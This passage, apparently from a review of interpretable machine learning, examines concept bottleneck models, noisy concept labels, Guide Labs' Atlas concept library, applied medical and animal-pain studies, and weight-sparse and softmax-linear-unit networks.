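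Interventions cannot fully repair the damage from noisy labels, because the last layer has also learned from bad concept values. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the model was less accurate when given perfect concepts than the model trained on clean labels was with no interventions. Models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistaken corrections.

The model got 85.4 percent of concepts right but only 4.0 percent of species because its errors were concentrated in about 23 percent of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible. At the highest noise level, it got 98.6 percent of the other concepts right but only 39.6 percent of the susceptible ones, which is worse than chance. The model had probably learned to predict "no" by default, which is right for most attributes of most birds but wrong for the ones that make a species recognisable. For 189 of the 200 species,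 the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

This concentration makes corrections more efficient if one knows which concepts to correct. Park and colleagues ranked concepts by the model's uncertainty about them. With 20 percent of labels flipped, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50 to 82 percent, whereas correcting ten random ones raised it to only 62. But a person has to make these corrections for each photograph, so some of the labelling work saved before training has to be done when the model is in use.

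They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+\varepsilon)$$

This added 3.9 points of accuracy at 20 percent noise, 1.0 at 40 percent and 4.7 with clean labels, so it seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for bad labels. Park and colleagues also mention that Penaloza and others changed the training objective to make it less sensitive to wrong labels.

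The experiment is harsher than reality in that a majority vote across the roughly 30 training photographs per species would have removed nearly all the errors at 20 percent noise before training. But it is also milder, because its errors are random, whereas a machine labeller's are more likely to follow a pattern. Random flips below 50 percent leave the correct value the more common one, so a network with enough data could in principle still learn it. If CLIP labels every dark brown wing as black, however, more photographs only reinforce the mistake. Park and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

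### Missing concepts compared with wrong ones

Leaving a concept off the list may reduce accuracy less than labelling it badly. Parisini and colleagues trained bottleneck models with a weak concept loss and found that accuracy hardly fell when they cut the bird list to 22 attributes. Park and colleagues' model lost 24 points when a fifth of the labels were flipped. The models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

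For someone with a limited budget, this suggests labelling fewer concepts more carefully. But a shorter list causes more leakage, and people cannot correct concepts it leaves out.

### How many concepts people can use

A short list also suits the people who read the explanations. In 2023, Ramaswamy and others reported that explanations became much less useful once they involved more than about 32 concepts, and that users preferred a handful. They also found that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

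Later results agree with the second finding for some datasets. On AwA2 with clean labels, Park and colleagues' model predicted 78.5 percent of yes/no concepts correctly, but identified the correct species out of 50 in 86.5 percent of photographs. AwA2 gives every animal of a species the same attributes, so looking up those of the predicted species would have given more accurate concept values than the model's own. The gap was similar on the celebrity photographs, where the model scored 0.95 on the task and 0.75 on the concepts. On the coloured solids, both scores were 0.99. Plainly visible concepts, such as colour, seem easy to predict when the labels are correct.

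There is less evidence on the number of concepts. In Panousis and Marcos's study with 50 people, the number of concepts displayed had no detectable effect on trust once the analysis accounted for Clarity. But Clarity scores are higher for models that use few concepts, so this does not show that people cope equally well with long lists. The study measured people's trust in the model, not their understanding of it.

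Steerling-8B is at the limit by this standard. It uses up to 32 named concepts for each token, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens, so a reader could only work with a summary of the strongest concepts across a passage.

### Atlas: from documents to tags

A concept library for a general language model has to cover nearly everything people write about, and Guide Labs found no suitable existing one. A dictionary of 40,000 common words lacks ideas that take more than one word to name, and lists made for a particular task, such as rating reviews, are too narrow. Guide Labs therefore built its own library with a system called Atlas.

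The first stage began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Guide Labs split them into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long, because a tag for a whole document would blur its separate ideas. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an openly available language model, then wrote short free-form tags for each chunk. A chunk from an article about Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "informational guide", "technical" and "random generation".

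Guide Labs chose the kinds of tags the model would write by designing a form with four to six fields for each type of text. For web pages, the fields covered topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For mathematics, they included problem type, proof technique, notation and difficulty. For code, they included design pattern and algorithm structure.

This stage produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were unique. Guide Labs deliberately let the model write too many, since later steps can merge duplicates but cannot recover an idea that was never tagged. Guide Labs chose the model more for reliability than ability, because if even 1 percent of its answers had departed from the required format, 440,000 chunks would have been unusable. Phi models tended to get stuck repeating text, and a smaller Qwen model often filled in the wrong number of fields.

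### From tags to 33,000 concepts

In the second stage, Guide Labs turned each of the 14 million tags into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped tags with similar lists into 80,000 clusters. It chose 80,000 after trying between 100 and 100,000 clusters. Too few clusters group unrelated ideas together, and too many split a single idea across several clusters.

Mistral rated from 1 to 10 how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, using separate samples from the centre, from the edge and at random from the whole cluster. Guide Labs kept a cluster only if the centre scored at least 9, the edge at least 7 and the random sample at least 8. About 17,000 clusters failed. One cluster that Guide Labs cites as incoherent contains "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common but their spelling.

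Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. To remove near-duplicates, Guide Labs linked concepts with very similar descriptions, found groups of closely linked concepts, and had a language model write one new entry for each group. Several rounds of this reduced the list from about 62,000 concepts to just over 33,000.

Merging can remove distinctions that a specialist would want to keep. In Guide Labs' example, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become one concept. The similarity threshold also fell from 0.95 to 0.85 over the rounds, so later merges joined concepts that were less alike.

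The library's mix of subjects reflects the documents used to build it. When Guide Labs sorted the concepts by the Library of Congress classification, 38 percent fell under science, 15 percent each under technology and social sciences, and 8 percent, or about 2,700 concepts, under medicine. Whether the medical concepts include a sign such as joint space narrowing depends on how often the documents mention it and whether it was kept when concepts were merged.

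### An annotator for the rest of the text

Labelling all 11 billion passages of the training text with 33,732 concepts takes nearly $4\times10^{14}$ yes/no decisions. In the third stage, Guide Labs trained a small annotator to make them. For training data, Guide Labs took passages that already had tags and replaced each tag with the concept it had been grouped into. It then selected 2.9 million of these passages, favouring rare concepts, and used 2.3 million for training and the rest for testing.

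The training data only indicates which concepts are present. If a chunk about a court case has no tag for "contract law", the concept may be absent, or Mistral may not have mentioned it. The annotator's training objective therefore does not treat missing labels as definite negatives. Missing labels also make ordinary measures of precision unreliable, because a correct prediction can be counted as a mistake.

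Guide Labs therefore had Mistral rate the labels on a scale from 1 (not present) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. So the library is reasonably faithful to the tags, but the labels that Steerling-8B learned from are noticeably worse.

Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 as a success, though its instructions to the judge define a 2 as a weak or tangential connection. By this standard, 97.5 percent of the tags passed. Such leniency suits a stage meant to miss nothing, but a passing rating doesn't establish that a label is right.

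The judge is also the model that wrote the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts. If it misinterprets a technical term when labelling, it may well rate the resulting label as correct. Guide Labs compared its ratings with human ratings on a sample of 50 chunks each for the tags and the concepts, and the human ratings were about 0.4 points higher. This is some evidence that the judge is not too lenient, though 50 chunks cannot cover the specialised parts of the library. Guide Labs reports no human ratings for the annotator's predictions.

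None of these ratings measure how many concepts the annotator misses, because the judge rates only the concepts the annotator assigned. Misses matter because Steerling's concept loss appears to treat every unassigned concept as absent. In the test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. If it missed another eight, only 0.02 percent of the yes/no values would be wrong, but half of the concepts present in the chunk would be labeled absent. The noise levels in Park and colleagues' experiments therefore can't be applied to a library of this size.

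### The human study of Atlas

A fluent name does not guarantee that a cluster corresponds to an idea people recognise. To test this, Guide Labs listed the words that are unusually common in the passages labelled with a concept. The measure is called lift:

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "mortgage" makes up 1 percent of the words in passages with a certain concept but 0.01 percent of all words, its lift is 100.

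In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts from different parts of the library. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, a borderline one in 27 percent and none in 17 percent.

In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the names from the first phase 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs had chosen them, so the raters were paying attention to meaning and not just approving any plausible name.

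The Atlas names had an advantage, because Mistral wrote them after seeing 50 to 100 tags from the cluster, while the human writers saw only the word lists. The result still shows that the names are generally good descriptions of the word patterns. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1 percent of the library. Guide Labs acknowledges that it tests the naming procedure, not each concept, and that the raters may have lacked the expertise some concepts need. Raters also saw word lists instead of passages, so the study does not test whether the annotator applies the concepts correctly.

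### Where domain knowledge is still needed

Atlas removes nearly all the work of labelling individual examples, and for a general language model there is no realistic alternative. Guide Labs reports at most a few thousand human judgements for over a trillion tokens, whereas the bird collection needed millions for fewer than 12,000 photographs.

People still need domain knowledge, but largely at other steps. Somebody had to know that proof technique is worth recording for mathematics and design pattern for code, which documents to include, and how similar two concepts must be to count as one. The total of 33,732 concepts also includes fixed lists that Guide Labs drew up directly, with about 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). The clustering finds concepts that are common in the text, which may not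 be the ones that matter most to people who want to monitor or steer a model.

Automation has reduced checking more than any other part of the work, perhaps too much. A specialist who wants to rely on 50 legal concepts would have to examine passages with and without each label. This is manageable for one field, but not for the whole library. Guide Labs says that uses like this one need further audits.

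Expert labels can also improve the machine's labels directly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, start from the idea that a vision-language model may answer questions about single images badly while still placing similar images close together. An expert labels a small number of images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the others. It treats two images with embeddings $z$ and $z'$ as similar to the degree

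$$\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are numbers fitted to the data. An image close to several labelled red wings probably has a red wing too, while an image far from all labelled ones gets an uncertain value. The expert can then label the most uncertain concepts next.

Debole and colleagues report that adding expert labels for as little as 1 percent of the data makes concepts more accurate than machine labels alone do. How well this works probably depends on the task. In a collection with 4,800 training photographs of 200 bird species, 1 percent would be 48 photographs, or about one for every four species. An attribute found in only a few species might not appear in any of the 48, so an expert would have to choose the photographs with rare attributes in mind.

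## Applied studies in medicine and animal care

Doctors and vets already have terms for what they see, so model designers can use those as concepts instead of inventing their own. Unlike most image benchmarks, applied studies involve small datasets and mistakes that could harm a patient or an animal.

### Skin lesions and two facts from the records

In an early study, Chen and colleagues tried concept whitening on 9,058 magnified photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, a public collection. The network predicted whether each lesion was malignant. They chose the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" because the archive already recorded them.

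Balanced accuracy was 71.7 percent for the ordinary network and 72.3 percent for the whitened one. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening itself helped, because the images are so similar that their features are highly correlated. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only about 1,800 test images.

To find out which axes the whitened network used, the researchers shuffled the values on one axis at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes, but the most important axis had no assigned concept and seemed to respond to the borders of lesions. As with the scene photographs, the constraint left the network free to use signs other than the assigned concepts. An irregular border is a well-known warning sign, but the archive had no labels for it, so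 a physician would have had to supply them.

Other collections do have labels from dermatologists. In Derm7pt, experts recorded seven signs from a checklist, such as streaks and a blue-whitish veil. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports that two concept models ranked an image with a given sign above one without it 82 and 85 percent of the time, on average. However, this test counts both typical and atypical pigment networks as "present", so a model could do well without distinguishing a harmless network from a suspicious one.

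### Pain in sheep faces

Trained observers can score a sheep's pain from its ears, eyes and nose with the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale, but commercial flocks are too large for anyone to examine every face. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a network to grade pain from a photograph as absent, moderate or severe. The network's concepts are eight states from the scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". The 484 photographs contain 1,941 labelled ears, eyes and noses. The network scores the possible states of each part, keeps the highest score for each state across the face, and computes the grade from these eight scores with a linear layer.

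The scale assigns each state a pain level, and the correct grade for a photograph is the highest level of any labelled part. The concepts therefore contain all the information needed to determine the grade, and a linear layer given the true states could in principle grade every photograph correctly. Because the grade is derived from these labels, it records what observers saw on the face and is not an independent measurement of pain.

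Because 334 of the photographs show no pain, a model that always answers "no pain" is 69 percent accurate. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore rely mainly on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of photographs on which the model's prediction matches the label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of the three grades occurs in the predictions and in the labels. For the model that always predicts "no pain", both are 0.69, so kappa is 0. A perfect model scores 1.

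The bottleneck had a kappa of 0.524 and an accuracy of 80.4 percent, compared with 0.609 and 83.1 percent for the best opaque model in the main comparison. The loss is clearer in kappa, which was 14 percent lower, than in accuracy, which was 2.7 points lower. The size of the loss is uncertain because kappa varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between the five test splits.

The two models also differ in that the bottleneck exchanges information between parts of the face before scoring their states, while the opaque model does not. Other runs in the study compare more closely matched models. With the exchange, kappa was 0.595 for an opaque model and 0.524 for the bottleneck. Without it, the figures were 0.609 and 0.446, so the loss more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16. The exchange helps the bottleneck with grading, but it makes the score for an eye depend partly on the ears and nose. Removing it raised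 concept accuracy from 80.1 to 91.1 percent.

The concept labels do not seem to have lowered kappa. When the researchers trained the same bottleneck without them, kappa was practically unchanged at 0.528, while concept accuracy fell to 10.9 percent. The loss therefore comes from making the model base its answer on only eight numbers. Eight correct numbers would be enough, so the problem is probably learning to compute them from a few hundred photographs.

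An earlier version of the model could still grade the photograph directly, as an ordinary network does, but also had a mechanism that compared each part of the face with written descriptions of the clinical signs. It had a kappa of 0.578 and produced fluent explanations that named those signs. But deleting a description changed the model's score for its chosen grade by only about 0.0001, so the explanations were almost unrelated to how the model graded the photograph.

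### Recall and base rates

The bottleneck's concept accuracy is 80.1 percent, lower than the 86.9 percent a model would get by always naming the most common state of each part of the face. The next table breaks the result down by state. The last column divides recall (the share of a state's examples found) by the state's base rate (its share of the labels for that part).

| State | Examples | Base rate | Recall | Recall ÷ base rate |
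|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% | 5.8 |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% | 8.3 |
| Eye open | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% | 4.1 |
| Nose, shallow U | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% | 0.3 |
| Nose, shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% | 3.5 |
| Nose, extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

The bottleneck found 32.4 percent of the flipped ears. Labelling 3.9 percent of ears "flipped" at random would find only 3.9 percent of them, so the bottleneck did much better than chance, but it still missed about two-thirds. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because flat ears and open eyes make up 72 percent of the labels.

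Recall can also mislead, since a model that labelled every ear as flipped would find all the flipped ones. The model's recall for eyes was not inflated in this way, as the figures imply that it labelled about 77 eyes as partly closed and was right about 61 of them.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán say overall accuracy is low because the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones, but their table suggests the cause is its poor accuracy on noses. On ears and eyes, the model was right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for always naming the common state. On noses it was right only about 26 percent of the time, which alone pulls the total below the baseline.

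The nose detector also shows that a model can reach a correct answer using a wrong concept. An extended V is the most severe nose state and occurs only once in the collection. Yet in twelve test photographs, the model assigned it to six of the eleven noses, all of them relaxed, and counted it as evidence against pain. The detector had apparently learned some other feature of pain-free sheep. The grades were often correct, but a farmer reading the explanation would have seen a tense muzzle given as a reason that a sheep was comfortable.

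### Eye tumours and doctors who adjust the concepts

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes interventions by clinicians as a key advantage of concept bottleneck models. In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system that allows such interventions, to distinguish three tumours of the choroid, a layer at the back of the eye: melanoma, a metastasis from another cancer, and a benign haemangioma. The 750 patients all came from one hospital in Beijing and had up to three kinds of scan, an ultrasound and two that use dyes.

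The 103 concepts, such as "late-stage staining", came from written reports on 97 patients. GPT-4 extracted them, and two senior ophthalmologists checked the list, removing 5 concepts and adding 12. A linear layer then computed the diagnosis from the concept scores.

With all three scans, the concept model had an F1 score of 91.0 percent, compared with 89.2 for the opaque model. With ultrasound alone, it scored 65.6 percent and the opaque model scored 72.1. Wu and colleagues report no statistically significant differences, but the test set had only about 57 patients. Each patient therefore accounts for almost two points of accuracy, and a loss of several points could easily go undetected.

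The concept detectors were more than 90 percent accurate for every concept in the dye scans and more than 80 percent accurate for every concept in ultrasound, which the paper presents as a sign of quality. But the average patient has only about 3 of the 47 concepts for one dye, 2 of the 30 for the other and 5 of the 26 for ultrasound, so always answering "absent" would be right about 94, 93 and 81 percent of the time. A better test compared the model's ten strongest concepts for each patient with ophthalmologists' annotations, and only 54 percent of those concepts were correct.

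Eight doctors diagnosed patients first without the model and then with its strongest concepts, whose scores they could adjust. The six residents' accuracy rose from 51.9 to 65.5 percent, and their F1 rose from 38.5 to 54.7. The two senior doctors' accuracy stayed at 91.4 percent.

This is encouraging evidence that the system helps inexperienced doctors, but it does not show that the concepts caused the improvement. No comparison group received an opaque model's answer, and a second look at the same patients may have helped by itself. Even with assistance, the residents' F1 was far below the model's, so they would have done better by copying its diagnosis. If their patients had the same mix of tumours as the test set, answering "melanoma" every time would have been right for about 68 percent of patients.

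The study also doesn't separate the effect of reading the concepts from that of adjusting them. Adjusting only one concept may have little effect. In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, setting any single concept to zero changed the F1 score of 93.79 percent by less than one point. Results for individual patients could change more than this overall score, but a doctor may well have to correct several concepts to change a diagnosis.

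### Prostate tissue and disagreement among experts

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, using Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, of which 5 is the most aggressive. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, trained a network to mark these patterns in 1,015 tissue images from three institutions. The network predicts descriptions that pathologists use, such as "poorly formed glands". In each image, three pathologists from a group of 47 outlined the features that matched these descriptions. Each description belongs to one Gleason pattern, so a fixed table converts the network's prediction into a pattern.

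Networks trained on the descriptions averaged a Dice score of 0.713 over three runs, compared with 0.691, also over three runs, for networks trained directly on the patterns. The Dice score is twice the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the sum of their areas.

The way the researchers combined the labels affected performance far more than the constraint did. If two pathologists mark a spot as poorly formed glands and the third marks it as something else, a majority vote discards the third opinion. "Soft" labels keep it by giving the two descriptions weights of two thirds and one third. With the same type of loss function, networks trained on soft labels for the descriptions reached a Dice score of 0.625, averaged equally over the classes, while those trained on majority votes reached 0.168. A team that tried only majority votes might have concluded that the concepts severely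 reduce performance.

The pathologists also disagreed more when the vocabulary was more detailed. At least two of the three agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5 percent of the tissue area, on the description for 86.4 percent, and on a finer set of descriptions for 67.8 percent. Mittmann and colleagues therefore used the coarser descriptions for their main model, giving up detail for more reliable labels.

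The model never gave the rarest descriptions as its most likely answer, including comedonecrosis, which pathologists need to look for when they assess a patient's risk. The pathologists often disagreed about comedonecrosis, and over half of the area marked as such was also labeled "solid groups of tumor cells" by at least one of them. Both descriptions belong to pattern 5, so the model can get the grade right and still miss comedonecrosis.

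### Chest X-rays and a weak baseline

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, predicted five conditions, including pneumonia and cardiac failure, or the absence of any, from 40,083 X-rays. Software labelled all the images by searching the accompanying reports for the diagnoses and for phrases that stand for 11 concepts, such as "enlarged heart".

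One radiologist also rated the link between each concept and each diagnosis as strong, weak or absent, and allowed 21 of the 66 possible links. The model treats concepts as effects of disease:

$$P(c_k=1\mid y)=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from condition $j$ to concept $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the probability that the concept appears without any of the conditions. As an invented example, suppose pneumonia causes opacities with probability 0.5, cardiac failure causes them with probability 0.4, and $\lambda_k$ is 0.1. A patient with both conditions then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73. Bayes' rule is then used to estimate the conditions from the predicted concepts.

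AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with a condition above one without it. The model scored 0.797 with the radiologist's links and 0.763 when it learned all the links from data. An ordinary bottleneck with a decision tree scored 0.736, and the opaque network scored 0.683. The radiologist's 66 ratings therefore added 0.034, a good gain for very little work. Without them, the model learned, for example, to link a collapsed lung with an "unremarkable" X-ray.

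The gain of 0.114 over the opaque network is much harder to attribute to the constraint. The same type of network recognised the concept "enlarged heart" with an AUROC of 0.865 and "pleural disease" with 0.842, and the radiologist linked these strongly to cardiac failure and pleural effusion. An opaque network that can detect such signs should probably average more than 0.683 on the diagnoses, so the low average suggests that it was poorly trained. The labels also give the bottleneck an advantage, because concepts and diagnoses come from the same reports and are likely to share errors.

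### Comparing the losses

| Task | Measure | Opaque | With concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Balanced accuracy | 71.7% | 72.3% | +0.6 points |
| Sheep pain | Kappa | 0.609 | 0.524 | −0.085 |
| Sheep pain | Accuracy | 83.1% | 80.4% | −2.7 points |
| Eye tumours, all scans | F1 | 89.2% | 91.0% | +1.8 points |
| Eye tumours, ultrasound | F1 | 72.1% | 65.6% | −6.5 points |
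| Prostate tissue | Dice | 0.691 | 0.713 | +0.022 |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.683 | 0.797 | +0.114 |

The measures differ too much to average meaningfully, but the largest gain was over the weakest baseline. The sheep study, which gave all its main models the same test splits, image encoder and training budget, found a loss. The prostate result is the best evidence that using a professional vocabulary need not reduce performance. The prostate study's concepts, like the ten clinical signs for knee x-rays, are the ones experts use to assign the grade.

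None of these measures reflects how much harm different mistakes would do in practice. Ordinary kappa, for instance, penalises rating severe pain as "pain-free" no more than rating it as "moderate". The sheep bottleneck model rated at least one sheep in severe pain as pain-free. It read the ears, eyes and nose all as relaxed, so its explanation supported the wrong answer. The 24 photographs of severe pain are too few to show how often this would happen. If a model detected half of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and the rate could differ for another breed or farm.

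## Constraints that need no list of concepts

The applied studies could take their concepts from checklists and grading scales that experts already use. Where no such vocabulary exists, a designer can instead constrain the network's form, for instance by allowing each unit only a few connections, and let training determine what the units represent. No one then has to list concepts or label examples with them, but this approach has its own drawbacks.

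### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced an early design of this kind in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). As Sinha and Zhang describe it, one part of the network turns the input $x$ into concept values $g_j(x)$, which it learns from the task labels alone. A second part computes a relevance $w_j(x)$ for each concept, and the score for an answer is the weighted sum

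$$s(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,g_j(x)$$

This resembles the linear last layer of a concept bottleneck, except that the weights depend on the input. Without further restrictions, the network could keep one concept value at 1 for every input and use that concept's weight to compute the whole answer. It would then be as accurate as an opaque model, but its explanations would be uninformative.

A stability penalty discourages this. During training, it penalises the size of

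$$\nabla_x s(x)-\sum_j w_j(x)\,\nabla_x g_j(x)$$

The first term is how the score changes when the input changes slightly, and the second is how it would change if the relevances stayed the same. Suppose the input is a single number, the only concept is $g(x)=x$, and its relevance is $w(x)=1+3x$. At $x=1$ the relevance is 4, so a reader would expect raising the concept by 0.1 to add 0.4 to the score. It adds 0.73, because the relevance rises too.

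How much accuracy the network loses depends on the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the design need not lose any. A heavy penalty makes the score nearly linear in the concepts around each input, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the task. An accuracy figure for such a network therefore means little without the penalty's weight. The penalty also roughly doubles the computation for each training step because it involves gradients.

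Sinha and Zhang note that these networks need no human labelling but consider them less trustworthy than networks with labelled concepts, because nobody controls what they learn. They also describe a compromise by Sawada and Nakamura, who added unlabelled concepts to a bottleneck's labelled ones. Sawada and Nakamura theorized that bottlenecks leak because they are too small to hold the information the task needs.

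### Holding most weights at zero

A self-explaining network constrains only the last step, so the parts that compute the concepts and relevances can be ordinary opaque networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained every layer. They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 percent and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

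A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs for other things. To test whether this makes the model easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that can do the task alone.

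The search removes neurons and other small components (nodes) by fixing each at its average value. It looks for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes. A model's overall score is the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

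The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar language loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model depends on them. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies the type of quote to the end of the string.

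Circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. Gao and colleagues tested understanding more directly by using another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a sparse model can reveal weaknesses that ordinary models share.

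Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, however, and chose them because they looked simple. Counting connections to the rest of the network, the main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections and the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. They also acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches what the model really does.

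### The computation needed for equal capability

The 16-fold difference comes from comparing models of equal capability, not equal computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable capability, both in training and in use, whereas the concept module adds 3.4 percent to the operations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Sparse models need more partly because their training procedure still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, and because many neurons stop responding to anything during training. Better software and training methods could reduce the extra computation, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

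With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its language loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, since training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. More training text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. In Guide Labs' experiments, by contrast, more text made concepts match their names better.

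So far, widening models has helped only up to a limit. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly 1 percent or less of the number in Steerling-8B. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that this limit remains and that the models still need much more computation.

A July follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested one of the sparse models trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense ones. This helps address a weakness of circuits, which explain a weight's role in only one task even though it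 can play different roles in others.

Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid losing capability by keeping the dense model and training a sparse one alongside it as an interpretable stand-in. Learned maps called bridges translate activations between the two at every layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. These were preliminary tests on a four-layer model. A bridged model might need less computation if it only has to cover a narrow subject, such as deception.

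### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt required far less computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. If the neurons in a layer receive inputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the output of neuron $i$ is

$$z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a softmax linear unit, strong inputs suppress weak ones. Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 have outputs of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. This encourages the model to represent a concept with one strong neuron instead of a mixture of several. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reports little or no loss of performance. In blinded tests, the function increased the share of neurons that people could readily interpret, from 35 percent to 60 percent according to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

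According to the summary, the change may also have made other features harder to find. The suppressed outputs are small but not zero, so later layers can still use whatever information they contain. Someone who looks only at strong activations would miss this information, much as rounding a bottleneck's concept scores hides leakage.

Anthropic did not base its later work on this approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the model's architecture unchanged.

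### Naming the features afterwards

All three constraints leave the learned features without names, so people need domain knowledge after training instead of before it. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits. At that rate, the 500 hours a radiologist would need to label the knee x-rays would be enough to interpret about 60 such circuits. Any programmer can recognise the quotes and brackets that these circuits handle, but interpreting a unit that responds to a pattern in an x-ray would take a radiologist, and the pattern might have no accepted name.

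Writing the 20 tasks also required knowledge of Python. The researchers needed such tasks to isolate the circuits and compare their sizes, so even this method requires people to know in advance some of what the model should be able to do.

Naming features after training can save work, because people need to name only the ones they want to use. The same is true of the discovered concepts in Steerling-8B. But the model may have no unit for a property that matters. A team training a bottleneck would see from the concept accuracy that the model had learned "joint-space narrowing" badly, but a team that constrains only the structure has to search for such a unit after training and may not find one.

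A name may also describe a feature incompletely. In Gao and colleagues' more complex circuits, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some features also carry information in how strongly they are active. In the bracket circuit, for example, the strength represents the depth of nesting. "Inside a list" would be a reasonable name for such a feature, but it would leave out the depth, which is what the model uses the feature for.

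### If ordinary neurons are already readable

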